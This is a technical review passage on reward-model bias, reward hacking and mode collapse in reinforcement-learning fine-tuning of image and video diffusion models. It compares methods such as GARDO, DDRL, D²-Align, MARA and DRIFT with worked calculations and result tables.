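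HPSv3 also tended to prefer happy faces when the prompt asked for a negative emotion. Guo and colleagues edited happy faces to look angry, afraid or sad, and HPSv3 gave the face that matched the prompt the higher score in 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP did so in 96%, 79% and 95%. They also collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate effects such as blur or grain, and generated a clean image of each subject. When the prompt requested the effect, HPSv3 still scored the clean image 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15.

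The effect on trained generators varied. A version of FLUX trained with DanceGRPO on HPSv2.1 and CLIP often ignored the altered prompts. Its image for the altered prompt fit that prompt better than its image for the ordinary caption only about 36% of the time. It could still draw happy faces but did worse than the original FLUX on angry, fearful and sad ones. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained with Flow-GRPO on PickScore also produced more conventional images, but its success rate on the altered prompts was not significantly lower than before training.

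The strongest reply to Guo and colleagues is that a reward model that scores average preference should reflect the average. Most people do prefer a sharp photograph to a blurred one, and a product needs some default. Guo and colleagues partly accept this, writing that the reward models "do what they claimed", but they object that a majority's taste should not override an individual's explicit request.

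The reply works for a prompt that leaves the style open. It is weaker when the prompt specifies a style, because the scores are also supposed to reflect how well an image fits its prompt. It also matters whose preferences are averaged. PickScore was trained on the choices of people who had written their own prompts and presumably wanted what they asked for. HPSv2's raters judged images for other people's prompts and were told to put image quality ahead of agreement with the prompt. This could help explain why PickScore did so much better than HPSv2.1 in the test, though the two datasets differ in other ways.

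HPSv3 averages over an even narrower set of preferences. It accepted only raters who agreed with professional artists 80% of the time, and trained only on pairs for which the raters' combined confidence exceeded 95%. This removes careless answers, but also the pairs on which people's tastes differ.

A reward model that perfectly reflects average preferences does not ensure that the generator will reflect them too. Suppose 55% of people prefer style A to style B, and the original generator uses each style half the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's reward is about 0.2 higher than B's. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the exact solution multiplies the odds of A by e² ≈ 7.4, so the trained generator uses A 88% of the time. At β = 0.05 it uses A 98% of the time, so the 45% of people who prefer B almost never get it. The same calculation applies if A and B are groups of people shown in the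 images instead of styles.

### Matching the remedy to the source

Developers can best address rater bias while collecting the comparisons. In Mannering and colleagues' experiment, asking raters about fidelity instead of personal preference reduced the attractiveness effect but did not eliminate it. They also suggest having raters score each quality separately, as ImageReward's raters did. For style, developers could keep the comparisons on which raters disagree and adjust the score to each user's own choices.

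If the comparisons already exist, a correction to the score can remove part of the bias. Mannering and colleagues trained a network to predict attractiveness, A, and replaced each score S with

S_adjusted = S + b₀ · A + b₁

They chose b₀ and b₁ to make the adjusted score as independent of attractiveness as possible while changing the original scores little. On images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the adjustment reduced HPSv3's correlation with attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. They did not train a generator on the adjusted score. Doing so would add a second learned model whose errors training could exploit, and would require switching off the correction for prompts that ask for an attractive face.

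Correcting associations in the underlying network requires a different kind of data. Developers could train the reward model on matched images, such as a male and a female nurse, and require equal scores when the prompt doesn't specify gender. Cai and colleagues built 2.94 million pairs that would suit this purpose, although they labelled one gender as better in every pair. They avoided a neutral reward model because their video generator already showed mostly men, and they expected neutral scores to leave that imbalance in place.

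Their reasoning also applies to the KL penalty, the usual defence against over-optimisation. A stronger penalty limits how far training can amplify a bias, but the reference model may be biased itself, as this one was. A goal such as "half of the nurses should be men" requires a reward that scores a whole batch of images, since no single image can meet or miss it. Favouring the under-represented group, as Cai and colleagues did, is simpler, but the reward still favours that group once the balance is even, so the trainer has to count who appears in the output and stop training before the balance tips the other way.

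## GARDO and DDRL: restraining the model to prevent reward hacking

A KL penalty keeps the trained generator close to its reference model even where the reference is wrong, so it limits useful changes as well as harmful ones. *GRPO-Guard*, which proposes a method for limiting over-optimisation, reports that adding a penalty with β = 0.04 to Flow-GRPO made training on text rendering much less efficient. The penalty can also fail to prevent reward hacking, because a generator can start producing noise while its measured divergence stays level.

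Two methods from December 2025 address these problems. GARDO (gated and adaptive regularisation with diversity-aware optimisation) penalises only a few images at a time and lets the reference model change during training. DDRL (data-regularised diffusion reinforcement learning), from NVIDIA, replaces the penalty with the ordinary pre-training loss on real or synthetic data.

### GARDO penalises about one image in ten

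GARDO (He et al.) starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. If two samples are equally likely before fine-tuning, this solution makes the one with the higher proxy score more likely. That does harm only if the proxy ranks the two in the wrong order; otherwise, a penalty only slows down a change the trainer wants. GARDO therefore penalises only images whose proxy scores look suspicious.

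To find them, it uses two other reward models, the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. The measure of suspicion is

U(x) = w_proxy(x) − ½ · ( w_LAION(x) + w_ImageReward(x) )

where each w is the share of the other images in the batch that x outscores on that model. If an image beats 90% of the others on GenEval but only 20% and 30% on the other two models, U is 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65. If it beats 90% on all three, U is zero. At the start of training, the 10% of images with the highest U carry the KL penalty and the rest carry none. The program then adjusts this share when the average U moves outside its recent range, but it stayed at around 10% in the reported run.

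He and colleagues call U a measure of uncertainty, but the three models also disagree because they measure different things. An ugly picture of exactly four giraffes gets a high U even though its GenEval score is correct. The high U is useful if the trainer wants both accuracy and beauty. But the gate cannot detect a fault that all three models miss. Deformed hands may be one such fault, since the LAION predictor gave damaged images the higher score more than half the time in the test by Hong and colleagues.

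### The reference model moves with the generator

The exact solution also depends on how often the reference model produces each image. If it produces image B a hundred times less often than image A, B's reward must be higher by β · ln 100 ≈ 4.6β for the two to become equally likely. The GARDO paper argues that a fixed reference model therefore becomes more of an obstacle as training goes on. GARDO replaces the reference model with a copy of the current generator whenever the KL loss passes 0.0001, or after 100 training steps if it doesn't, so a run of 2,000 steps has at least about 20 resets.

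Each reset also loosens the tie to the original model. Suppose that the penalty covered every image and that training reached the exact optimum before each reset. The first optimum would be p_ref · exp(r/β). This would become the new reference model, and the next optimum would multiply it by exp(r/β) again. After n rounds, the result would be

pₙ ∝ p_ref · exp( n·r / β )

which is also the solution for a single run with a penalty of β/n. With GARDO's β of 0.04 and 20 rounds, the effective penalty would be only 0.002. Real training doesn't get that far between resets, so the tie loosens more slowly. Still, the penalty limits how fast the generator moves away from the original model, not how far it can eventually go.

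### Unusual good images count for more

GARDO's third part is meant to preserve variety. The DINOv3 network converts each image into a feature vector, and GARDO computes the cosine distance d from each image to its nearest neighbour among the 24 images for the same prompt. GARDO then multiplies the image's group-relative advantage by d if the advantage is positive and leaves it unchanged if it is negative.

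For example, suppose two images both have an advantage of +1, but one is at a distance of 0.05 from its nearest neighbour and the other at 0.20. Their new advantages are 0.05 and 0.20, so the more unusual image has four times as much influence, while an exact copy of another image has none. Multiplying by the distance d never makes a negative advantage positive, so the generator isn't rewarded for unusual images that score poorly.

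He and colleagues describe this as amplifying the reward for diverse images, but the published formula mostly shrinks it. Their diversity score for the original model is 21.84, which presumably means that images for the same prompt are about 0.22 apart on average, and an image's nearest neighbour is closer than that. The formula therefore shrinks positive advantages to a fraction of their size and leaves negative ones unchanged. Unless the code rescales the advantages, training puts more weight on avoiding bad images than on repeating good ones. The experiments don't isolate the effect of this imbalance.

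He and colleagues used a toy problem with several reward peaks. The multiplier alone was enough for the generator to find all of them, including one that the original model reached only a tenth as often as the others.

### GenEval scores with and without GARDO

He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps with each method. They measured the other scores on DrawBench prompts:

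| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | ImageReward | LAION aesthetic | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 0.83 | 5.07 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 0.73 | 4.80 | 15.6 |
| No penalty, no standard deviation | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 0.79 | 4.91 | 15.91 |
| Ordinary penalty, no standard deviation | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.5 | 0.97 | 5.15 | 21.73 |
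| GARDO without the diversity multiplier | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.1 | 0.90 | 5.01 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 0.95 | 5.09 | 24.95 |

Without a penalty, the generator reached 0.95 on GenEval but lost quality and variety. The ordinary penalty, with β = 0.01, prevented these losses but left the GenEval score at 0.81. GARDO reached 0.95 and avoided most of the losses.

The runs marked "no standard deviation" leave out the division by the standard deviation, which can magnify tiny differences in reward. This raised HPSv3 slightly, by 0.18, or about 6% of what the unpenalised run had lost, and lowered GenEval by only 0.01. In a similar experiment on text rendering, HPSv3 rose from 8.11 to 8.32 and diversity from 18.15 to 19.37.

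The gate and the resets together account for much of the remaining improvement, but no run tests them separately. Adding the diversity multiplier then raised both diversity and HPSv3, although the multiplier rewards difference rather than quality. This may be because unpenalised training on GenEval tends to converge on a few bare, blurry layouts, and the multiplier reduces the reward for repeating them.

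The ordinary penalty's 0.81 is its score after 2,000 steps, and longer training can raise it. Liu and colleagues trained for longer with a KL penalty and reached 0.95 with nearly undamaged images. GARDO's main demonstrated benefit on GenEval is therefore shorter training. It also saved time on text rendering, where its accuracy after 600 steps was 0.92, compared with 0.86 for the ordinary penalty and 0.93 for no penalty.

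The evidence for GARDO is stronger when the training method is DiffusionNFT. With the ordinary penalty, the GenEval score was 0.72 after 400 steps and 0.90 after 1,200, while HPSv3 fell from 11.51 to 10.04 between those points. GARDO reached 0.95 in 400 steps, with an HPSv3 of 12.17. Diversity fell from 21.84 in the original model to 14.57 with GARDO and 11.78 by the end of the unpenalised run, so GARDO reduced the loss of diversity but did not prevent it.

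A counting experiment tested whether GARDO helps a generator learn to do things that the original model cannot. He et al. trained on prompts for one to nine objects and tested on ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time, an unpenalised run 28% and GARDO 38%. They credit the resets, among other things, but the unpenalised run had no reference model restraining it, so GARDO's extra ten percentage points probably come from the diversity multiplier.

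A simpler way to use the two auxiliary models is to add their scores to the reward. He et al. tried this for text rendering, weighting accuracy at 80% and each auxiliary model's score at 10%, but accuracy rose much more slowly than with GARDO.

*GRPO-Guard* also restrains the model selectively, but does so by repairing the PPO safeguard. Flow-GRPO's probability ratios are biased, and in the measured run the safeguard's upper limit did not take effect at any denoising step. *GRPO-Guard* corrects the ratios so that the limit works. In human comparisons of 100 image pairs per task, people clearly preferred its images to Flow-GRPO's.

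### Is GARDO free of reward hacking?

The full title of the GARDO paper includes the phrase "without Reward Hacking". GARDO concludes that the unpenalised run without the standard deviation has not solved the problem, because its scores on metrics outside training are below the original model's. GARDO's own GenEval run also fails this strict standard, since its HPSv3 and PickScore results both ended below the original model's. The drop in PickScore is tiny, but the drop in HPSv3 is about 15% as large as the drop under unpenalised training.

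ImageReward and the aesthetic score, which the paper lists as "unseen" metrics, both rose above the original model's scores. However, GARDO uses these two auxiliary models to choose which images to penalise. It doesn't train the generator to raise their scores, so they affect training less directly than rewards would, but they are not fully held out. The ordinary penalty raised both scores even more without using either model, which suggests that GARDO's selection of images is not the only reason for the rise. CLIPScore also rose, from 28.2 to 29.4, but it measures something close to what the GenEval reward already measures.

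The diversity result has a similar weakness, since DINOv3 provides both the multiplier in training and the distances in the final measurement. The generator may have learned to vary features that DINOv3 is sensitive to, and the gain might be smaller if measured with a different network.

On text rendering, GARDO met the standard after 600 steps, when HPSv3 was 9.75 and PickScore 22.41. By 1,400 steps, accuracy had risen to 0.96, but HPSv3 had fallen to 9.51 and PickScore to 22.31. This slow decline would be expected from a reference model that moves. No people rated the images in any of these experiments, so the evidence supports a large reduction in reward hacking at a given training speed but doesn't show that reward hacking was eliminated.

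### Why a penalty on the model's own samples can fail

He and colleagues leave open whether GARDO would work for video generators, which need far more computing power. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) designed DDRL for that scale. In *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, they trace reward hacking to the samples used to compute the usual penalty.

That penalty compares the trained network's predictions with the reference network's on samples from the current generator. The reference network learned from noisy versions of real videos. Once the generator has drifted far from real data, its noisy videos are of a kind that was rare in the reference network's training data, so the reference network's predictions may be poor. If both networks make the same poor prediction, the penalty is zero. Small differences between their predictions at many steps can also add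 up to a large change in the finished video.

To demonstrate the problem, Ye and colleagues trained Cosmos2.5, NVIDIA's generator of physically realistic videos, with a large penalty of β = 0.1. The KL divergence levelled off about midway through training, but later versions of the model still produced videos with unrealistic noise textures.

A divergence that stays level isn't necessarily small, and even a small divergence allows obvious faults. Suppose that 90% of the trained generator's videos contain noise textures, but only one in 10,000 of the reference model's do. The divergence between the two models can then be as low as 8, which is almost nothing when averaged over all the numbers that make up a video. The experiment therefore shows that this penalty was too weak to prevent the fault, but not that poor predictions by the reference network were the reason.

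### Forward KL brings back the pre-training loss

DDRL reverses the direction of the divergence and computes it on data:

KL( p_data ‖ p_θ ) = average over the data of log( p_data / p_θ )

This forward KL grows when the generator makes real samples unlikely. The average is taken over a fixed dataset, so the generator's drift cannot affect which samples it includes. For the denoising steps, the forward KL equals the ordinary diffusion loss, apart from a constant and the weights of the steps. DDRL therefore combines reward training with continued pre-training, and it needs no reference model in memory. If the original dataset isn't available, the original model can generate a synthetic one before training.

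Simply swapping one divergence for the other would change the ideal solution. To keep the familiar exponential form, Ye and colleagues also transform the reward:

maximise E[ −exp( −(r(x, c) − Z) / β ) ] − KL( p_data ‖ p_θ )

At the optimum, the derivative with respect to the probability of each sample is zero:

−exp( −(r − Z) / β ) + p_data / p_θ = 0, so p_θ = p_data · exp( (r − Z) / β )

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The result is the canonical solution with the data in place of the reference model.

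The transformed reward can never exceed zero, so even an enormous score cannot make it worthwhile to generate something that the data exclude. But Ye and colleagues' proof doesn't cover the version they tested, which leaves out this transformation and uses ordinary group-relative advantages.

Without the transformation, forward KL penalizes bad samples only weakly. A generator that matched the data in 90% of its videos and produced pure noise in the other 10% would have a forward KL of only −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11. The usual KL would be infinite if the reference model never produced such noise. DDRL's practical success may therefore depend more on the network's shared weights. The weights that learn from the reward must also keep denoising real videos correctly, which probably leaves less room for distortions.

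The idea had worked on a smaller scale in robotics, where diffusion models can generate a robot's movements. *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (2024) compared penalties during preference training. On a door-opening task, performance changed by +40.0 with forward KL, +21.7 with the usual KL and −42.1 with no penalty.

### A million GPU-hours and 9,600 votes

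Ye and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter version of Cosmos2.5 on 256 GPUs and a 14-billion-parameter version on 1,024. Another 512 GPUs ran the reward models. The experiments used about a million GPU-hours, more than 15% of which went into finding good settings for the competing methods, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. The two rewards were VideoAlign, which averages scores for visual quality, motion and agreement with the prompt, and VBench, which averages five measures such as smooth motion and a consistent background.

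They first trained the smaller model on VideoAlign for 256 iterations and asked people to compare the results with the original model's videos. DDRL's videos won 32% of these comparisons and lost 16%, with the rest tied. One DanceGRPO run and two Flow-GRPO runs won 4% to 8% and lost 32% to 84%.

For the main comparison, the DDRL team reduced hacking by stopping every method after 128 iterations and averaging the weights over training. They also lowered the learning rate for the larger model. Fifteen people, about half of whom had co-written the paper, made about 9,600 comparisons without knowing which method had produced each video. The table shows the results for text-to-video generation after training on VideoAlign, with votes given as the percentage of comparisons each method won against DDRL minus the percentage it lost.

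| Method | Votes, 2 billion | Reward, 2 billion | Votes, 14 billion | Reward, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −22.9 | 0.408 | −8.4 | 0.359 |
| DanceGRPO | −10.5 | 0.715 | −4.9 | 0.494 |
| Flow-GRPO | −6.7 | 0.408 | −6.7 | 0.476 |
| DDRL | – | 0.604 | – | 0.555 |

DDRL was ahead in all 24 comparisons, which covered both rewards, both model sizes, and both text and images as the starting point. Each comparison used about 400 votes, so the margin of error is about 7 points if half the votes are ties. Roughly half of the leads are smaller than that, but chance is unlikely to explain 24 leads in the same direction.

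The votes don't clearly support another of Ye and colleagues' conclusions, that DDRL was the only method whose higher rewards came with videos that voters preferred. In seven of the eight settings, DanceGRPO lost to DDRL by less than the original model did, so people may well have preferred DanceGRPO's videos to the original model's. If so, DanceGRPO improved the videos less than DDRL did, but it didn't hack the reward in the sense of making them worse. A direct vote between DanceGRPO and the original model would have settled this for the shorter runs.

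VideoAlign's separate scores give better evidence of a problem with DanceGRPO. When the smaller model generated videos from text, DanceGRPO raised the scores for motion and visual quality but lowered the score for agreement with the prompt from 1.69 to 1.50. DDRL raised that score to 1.76 and also improved the other two, though by less than DanceGRPO did.

DDRL had two possible advantages in the video experiments: the direction of the KL divergence and continued training on high-quality videos. Ye and colleagues' image experiment separates them better, because they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text using only images generated by the original model, with no real data. Text accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.82, compared with 0.85 for DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, but people preferred DDRL's images to theirs by 53.0 and 22.1 points respectively. The other two methods tended to simplify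 the scene around large, centred lettering. Real data therefore cannot explain the whole benefit, although DDRL also used a lower learning rate, which may have helped to preserve the images.

For methods other than DDRL, Ye and colleagues suggest treating a rise of more than 10% in a trained model's diffusion loss on real data as a sign that its outputs are mostly hacked. This check needs no human votes, but it would be less informative for DDRL, which trains on that loss. NVIDIA has adopted DDRL for its own products and used it in training the released Cosmos2.5 models.

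GARDO and DDRL both restrain how much the generator changes. *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models* (November 2026) argues that the direction of the change matters too. Classifier-free guidance already improves images without reinforcement learning. For example, strong guidance raises the GenEval score of the image model Z-Image from 0.258 to 0.667. The proposed method uses DiffusionNFT-style training with an added term that favours changes in line with the effect of guidance, instead of discouraging all changes equally.

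### When to seek uncertainty and when to avoid it

GARDO restrains the generator on samples whose scores look uncertain, whereas SEIKO adds a bonus for uncertain samples. Both approaches can be right because only SEIKO can query the target reward again.

Suppose a reward model predicts 0.7 for sample A, with an error of at most 0.1, and 0.5 for sample B, with an error of at most 0.4. An optimistic method adds the possible error and ranks B higher, by 0.9 to 0.8. A cautious method subtracts it and ranks A higher, by 0.6 to 0.1. If B's target reward is actually 0.2, the optimistic method wastes some queries on B, but their results correct the prediction and the method returns to A. If it is 0.85, those queries show that B is better than A, which the cautious method would have missed. Without further queries, the optimistic method would train the generator to produce B, with no way to correct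 the prediction if B's target reward were only 0.2.

SEIKO's developers made the same distinction a few months later. *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) considers the case where a laboratory cannot add to its existing measurements. Its method, BRAID, keeps the KL penalty but trains on the predicted reward minus the uncertainty estimate, whereas SEIKO adds the estimate. With several reward models, BRAID uses the lowest prediction and SEIKO the highest.

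BRAID needs both forms of caution because they prevent different errors. The KL penalty discourages invalid samples, such as DNA sequences unlike any in nature. But a natural sequence can still be unlike those measured in the laboratory, and only the uncertainty term discourages the generator from relying on predictions for such sequences. In experiments on DNA and RNA sequences, BRAID achieved higher target rewards than the same training without the uncertainty term. These target rewards came from a network trained on separate measurements, not from the laboratory, and Uehara and colleagues used a limited number of queries to it to choose settings such as the strength of the caution.

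GARDO applies the same principle less directly than BRAID, which lowers the reward of an uncertain sample. GARDO leaves the reward unchanged and instead pulls the generator towards the reference model on that sample. BRAID's theory also requires an estimate of how far the reward model may be from the target, but GARDO measures only how much three proxies disagree.

In the same month as GARDO, Kang and colleagues still used an uncertainty bonus for SQDF. This was consistent with the principle, since their experiment allowed new queries in each round. Each round of Uehara and colleagues' SEIKO ends with training on the optimistic reward. In the last round, no further queries can correct an overestimated reward, so it would make sense to train the final generator without the bonus, or even with a conservative reward like BRAID's.

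New feedback also helps only if it measures what the trainer wants. More scores from the LAION predictor could not have shown that SEIKO's images no longer matched their prompts. When Uehara and colleagues tested BRAID on images, they noted that this predictor can give high scores to nearly identical images regardless of the prompt. They therefore set the target reward to an image's LAION score if LLaVA found the requested object in it, and to zero otherwise.

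## Preference mode collapse: why fine-tuned models repeat themselves

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025; presented at CVPR 2026) introduced the term preference mode collapse for failures like Flow-GRPO's convergence on one style under PickScore, along with a benchmark to measure them. It also proposes a remedy, D²-Align, which changes the reward rather than restraining the generator as GARDO and DDRL do.

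### Four measures of sameness

The benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four properties. Each prompt asks for something specific, such as a portrait of an elderly South Asian woman with arched eyebrows or a fire hydrant in the Rococo style. A program then measures how much the images differ:

- For identity, a face-recognition network converts each portrait into a vector, and the score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of portraits. A low score means that the faces differ.
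- For style, the program finds the real painting closest to each generated picture and counts how many different paintings come up. It estimates what the count would be with unlimited pictures and divides by the same estimate for real art.
- For layout, an object detector draws boxes around the objects in several images for one prompt. The score is 1 minus the average overlap between the boxes in different images.
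- For tone, the program adds up the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast across the images.

Only the layout score compares images generated from the same prompt. The other three mainly test whether the generator still changes its output when the prompt changes, so a generator could score well on them but produce the same image every time it gets the same prompt.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev with four methods, using HPSv2.1 as the reward model. SRPO and D²-Align both estimate the finished image from a noisy one in a single step and use the reward's gradient.

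| Method | Identity similarity (lower is better) | Style | Layout | Tone | HPSv2.1 | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.310 | 0.663 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.361 | 0.522 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.367 | 0.517 |
| SRPO | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 | 0.296 | 0.623 |
| D²-Align | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.343 | 0.636 |

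The two methods with the highest training reward lost the most variety. Flow-GRPO's style score fell by three quarters and its tone score by more than half. When 20 human evaluators chose which of the five models best showed the requested range of tones, they picked Flow-GRPO 7.7% of the time, the original model 26.7% and D²-Align 33.7%.

D²-Align also had a lower HPSv2.1 score than the two GRPO methods and trained for only 20 steps, compared with their 300, so part of its advantage could come from milder optimisation. A second set of runs, which added a CLIP reward, allows a fairer comparison because Flow-GRPO ended with an HPSv2.1 score of 0.343, the same as D²-Align had reached when trained on HPSv2.1 alone. Flow-GRPO's style score was 0.133 and its tone score 0.316, both well below D²-Align's. D²-Align therefore kept more variety at an equal HPSv2.1 score, although the two runs had different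 training rewards.

### How D²-Align corrects the reward

HPSv2.1 scores an image by the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the image and the prompt. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of an image that was too glossy. Shifting the prompt's embedding can therefore offset some of the reward model's bias. D²-Align learns such a shift, the vector b, instead of using a hand-picked word.

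In the first stage, the generator's weights stay fixed. The program adjusts b so that the generator's images score as highly as possible against the shifted embedding

ẽ = e₋ + ω · (e₊ − e₋)

where e₊ and e₋ are the prompt's embedding with b added and subtracted, each rescaled to length 1, and ω is 1.5. Without the rescaling, ẽ would simply be the original embedding plus 2b. In the second stage, b stays fixed and the generator trains by reward backpropagation on its score against ẽ. Every image now gets extra credit for features that point in the direction of b.

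Chen and colleagues describe this as removing the reward model's bias. However, the first stage uses no information about which features people dislike. It only raises the scores of images from the original generator, so b may capture what those images have in common, and the second stage would then reward the generator for keeping those shared features. If so, D²-Align works partly by pulling the generator towards the reference model.

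Another experiment fits this reading. When Chen and colleagues added the same vector to DanceGRPO's reward, the style score rose from 0.130 to 0.205 and GenEval from 0.522 to 0.641. But HPSv2.1 rose only to 0.319, a gain less than a fifth as large as DanceGRPO's without the vector.

### The ideal solution can be collapsed

A reward model's biases help determine which images a fine-tuned model repeats, but Jena and colleagues proved that training without a penalty ends in a single image per prompt even with a perfect reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) makes the same point about language models and adds that nobody would want a model that produced only one output, even if that output were the best.

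The usual answer is a KL penalty, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a formal argument that it prevents mode collapse. In the exact solution of the penalised objective, every option that the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same solution and reach the opposite conclusion, because they ask whether all the good outputs keep a high probability. For any two outputs a and b, the solution gives

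p_opt(a) / p_opt(b) = p_ref(a) / p_ref(b) · exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

Suppose that a prompt has three kinds of valid image, and that all images of one kind earn the same reward:

| Kind of image | Reward | Share in the reference model | Share at β = 0.1 | Share at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 45% | 55% | 81% |
| Second | 0.75 | 45% | 33% | 0.5% |
| Third | 0.80 | 10% | 12% | 18% |

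The first two kinds start out equally common, but the second has a reward 0.05 lower. At β = 0.1, this gap multiplies the ratio of the second kind to the first by e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61. At β = 0.01, the factor is e^(−5) ≈ 0.007, and the second kind almost disappears. Its probability is still above zero, consistent with the formal argument, but only about 12% of 24-image batches would include one. The 0.05 gap may be only reward-model error, in which case training has nearly eliminated a kind of image that was just as good as the first.

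The third kind earns the same reward as the first, but the first stays 4.5 times as common at every value of β. Weakening the penalty increases the third kind's share only because the second kind's share shrinks. GX-Chen and colleagues note that this situation is typical of rewards that only check whether an answer is correct, because every correct answer earns the same.

To become as common as the first kind, the third would need a reward that is higher by β · ln 4.5, or about 1.5β. GX-Chen and colleagues turn this condition into a method called MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation). The trainer sets a threshold for a good output, and the program picks the good output that is most likely under the reference model as an anchor. Each good output x then gets the reward

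r(anchor) + β · ( log p_ref(anchor) − log p_ref(x) )

If all three kinds count as good in the example, their rewards at β = 0.1 become 0.80, 0.80 and 0.95, and the ideal generator produces each kind a third of the time.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on language models and molecule generators. In one experiment, a small language model earned the full reward for answering either 1 or 2. With an ordinary KL penalty, the model settled on a single answer in all but one of the runs, usually the one the original model had favoured. With MARA, it gave both answers about equally often in many runs. On two drug-design tasks, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules than the standard method, but it did not consistently improve broader measures of their chemical variety.

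MARA would be harder to use on images because it requires the reference model's probability for each finished sample, which nobody can compute exactly for a diffusion model. It also gives the largest bonus to the least likely samples above the reward threshold. A strange image that the reward model wrongly scored above the threshold would therefore get a larger bonus than an ordinary good one.

### Training can go further than the ideal solution

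When rewards are equal, the ideal solution produces outputs in the same proportions as the reference model. The language model that settled on a single answer therefore collapsed further than the formula requires, unless the reference model already gave that answer almost every time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that such collapses follow from maximising the average reward, and that weak exploration doesn't fully explain them.

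*Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism as a feedback loop in which common outputs supply more of the training signal. In the example, a group of 24 images from the reference model would contain about 11 of the first kind and 2 of the third. Both kinds earn the same reward, but the first is reinforced more often, which makes it even more common in the next round.

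The KL penalty may act too late to prevent preference mode collapse. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that training computes the penalty on images from the current generator. Once the generator stops producing a kind of image, no sample remains that could raise its probability again.

### What pairwise distance measures

Most tests of the remedies report an average pairwise distance. The program generates N images for one prompt, converts each into a feature vector f(x) and computes

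D = 2 / ( N(N − 1) ) · Σ d( f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ) ), summed over all pairs i < j

where d is a distance such as 1 minus the cosine similarity. DreamSim and LPIPS are two such distances, which their developers designed to match how different images look to people.

Suppose that two images of the same kind are 0.2 apart and two images of different kinds are 0.6 apart. With the reference model's shares of 45%, 45% and 10%, two random images are of the same kind 41.5% of the time, so D is 0.415 × 0.2 + 0.585 × 0.6 ≈ 0.43. With the shares at β = 0.01, two random images are of the same kind 69% of the time and D falls to 0.32, which reflects the loss of the second kind.

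But defects in the images can also raise D. Suppose a generator produces only the first kind of image, with random smears and extra limbs that push its images 0.45 apart. D is then 0.45, higher than the reference model's, although two of the three kinds are gone. Random noise can also raise D if the feature network is sensitive to it.

The layout and tone scores in DivGenBench have similar weaknesses. To compare two images, the layout score adds up the overlaps of matching boxes and divides by the larger number of boxes. If one image shows three boats and another shows the same three boats plus two that the prompt didn't ask for, their similarity is at most 3/5, so a counting mistake lowers similarity just as a different layout would. A few badly overexposed images can raise the tone score.

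Recall is harder to inflate this way. It is the share of images in a reference collection that lie close to at least one generated image, and random damage seldom moves a generated image closer to reference images that the model had missed. But when the collection comes from the original generator, a fine-tuned model can also raise its recall by reproducing that generator's mistakes.

### DRIFT gives a bonus for being different

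The method in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, called DRIFT, makes variety part of the reward. For each image, the program measures how far it is from the other images for the same prompt, using DreamSim. It converts this distance into a second group-relative advantage and adds it to the ordinary one:

A_total = A_reward + λ · A_diversity

DRIFT keeps the two advantages separate until this step because the scale of the reward changes during training. It also caps the diversity bonus, because noisy or broken images lie far from all other images and would otherwise receive the largest bonus. GARDO handles the same risk by giving no diversity credit to images with below-average rewards. DRIFT has no such rule, so a poor but unusual image can still receive some bonus.

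Liu, Li and colleagues present a theorem that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. The theorem relies on a standard result about bonuses that cancel out over a whole path. Their bonus doesn't cancel out, because a term for the diversity of the finished image remains, so the theorem doesn't seem to apply to their method. This is good for the method, because a bonus that left the best policy unchanged would also leave it collapsed.

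DRIFT has two other parts. During training, it adds random noise to the prompt's embedding, which made the trained model's images more varied even when no noise was added to users' prompts. It also generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on the half that lie closest together. This gave a better balance of reward and variety than choosing images with widely spread rewards. In the *ExploreNet* experiments, widely spread rewards made training fastest, so speed and variety may call for opposite choices.

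Liu, Li and colleagues compared how varied the images were from versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium fine-tuned on PickScore, at matched reward. DiverseGRPO, another recent method, groups similar images and applies a stronger KL penalty in the early denoising steps.

| Method | DreamSim diversity | CLIP diversity | Recall of the original model's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.647 | 0.213 | 1.00 |
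| GRPO | 0.376 | 0.097 | 0.07 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.401 | 0.109 | 0.08 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.440 | 0.114 | 0.13 |
| GARDO | 0.444 | 0.118 | 0.14 |
| DRIFT | 0.469 | 0.124 | 0.17 |

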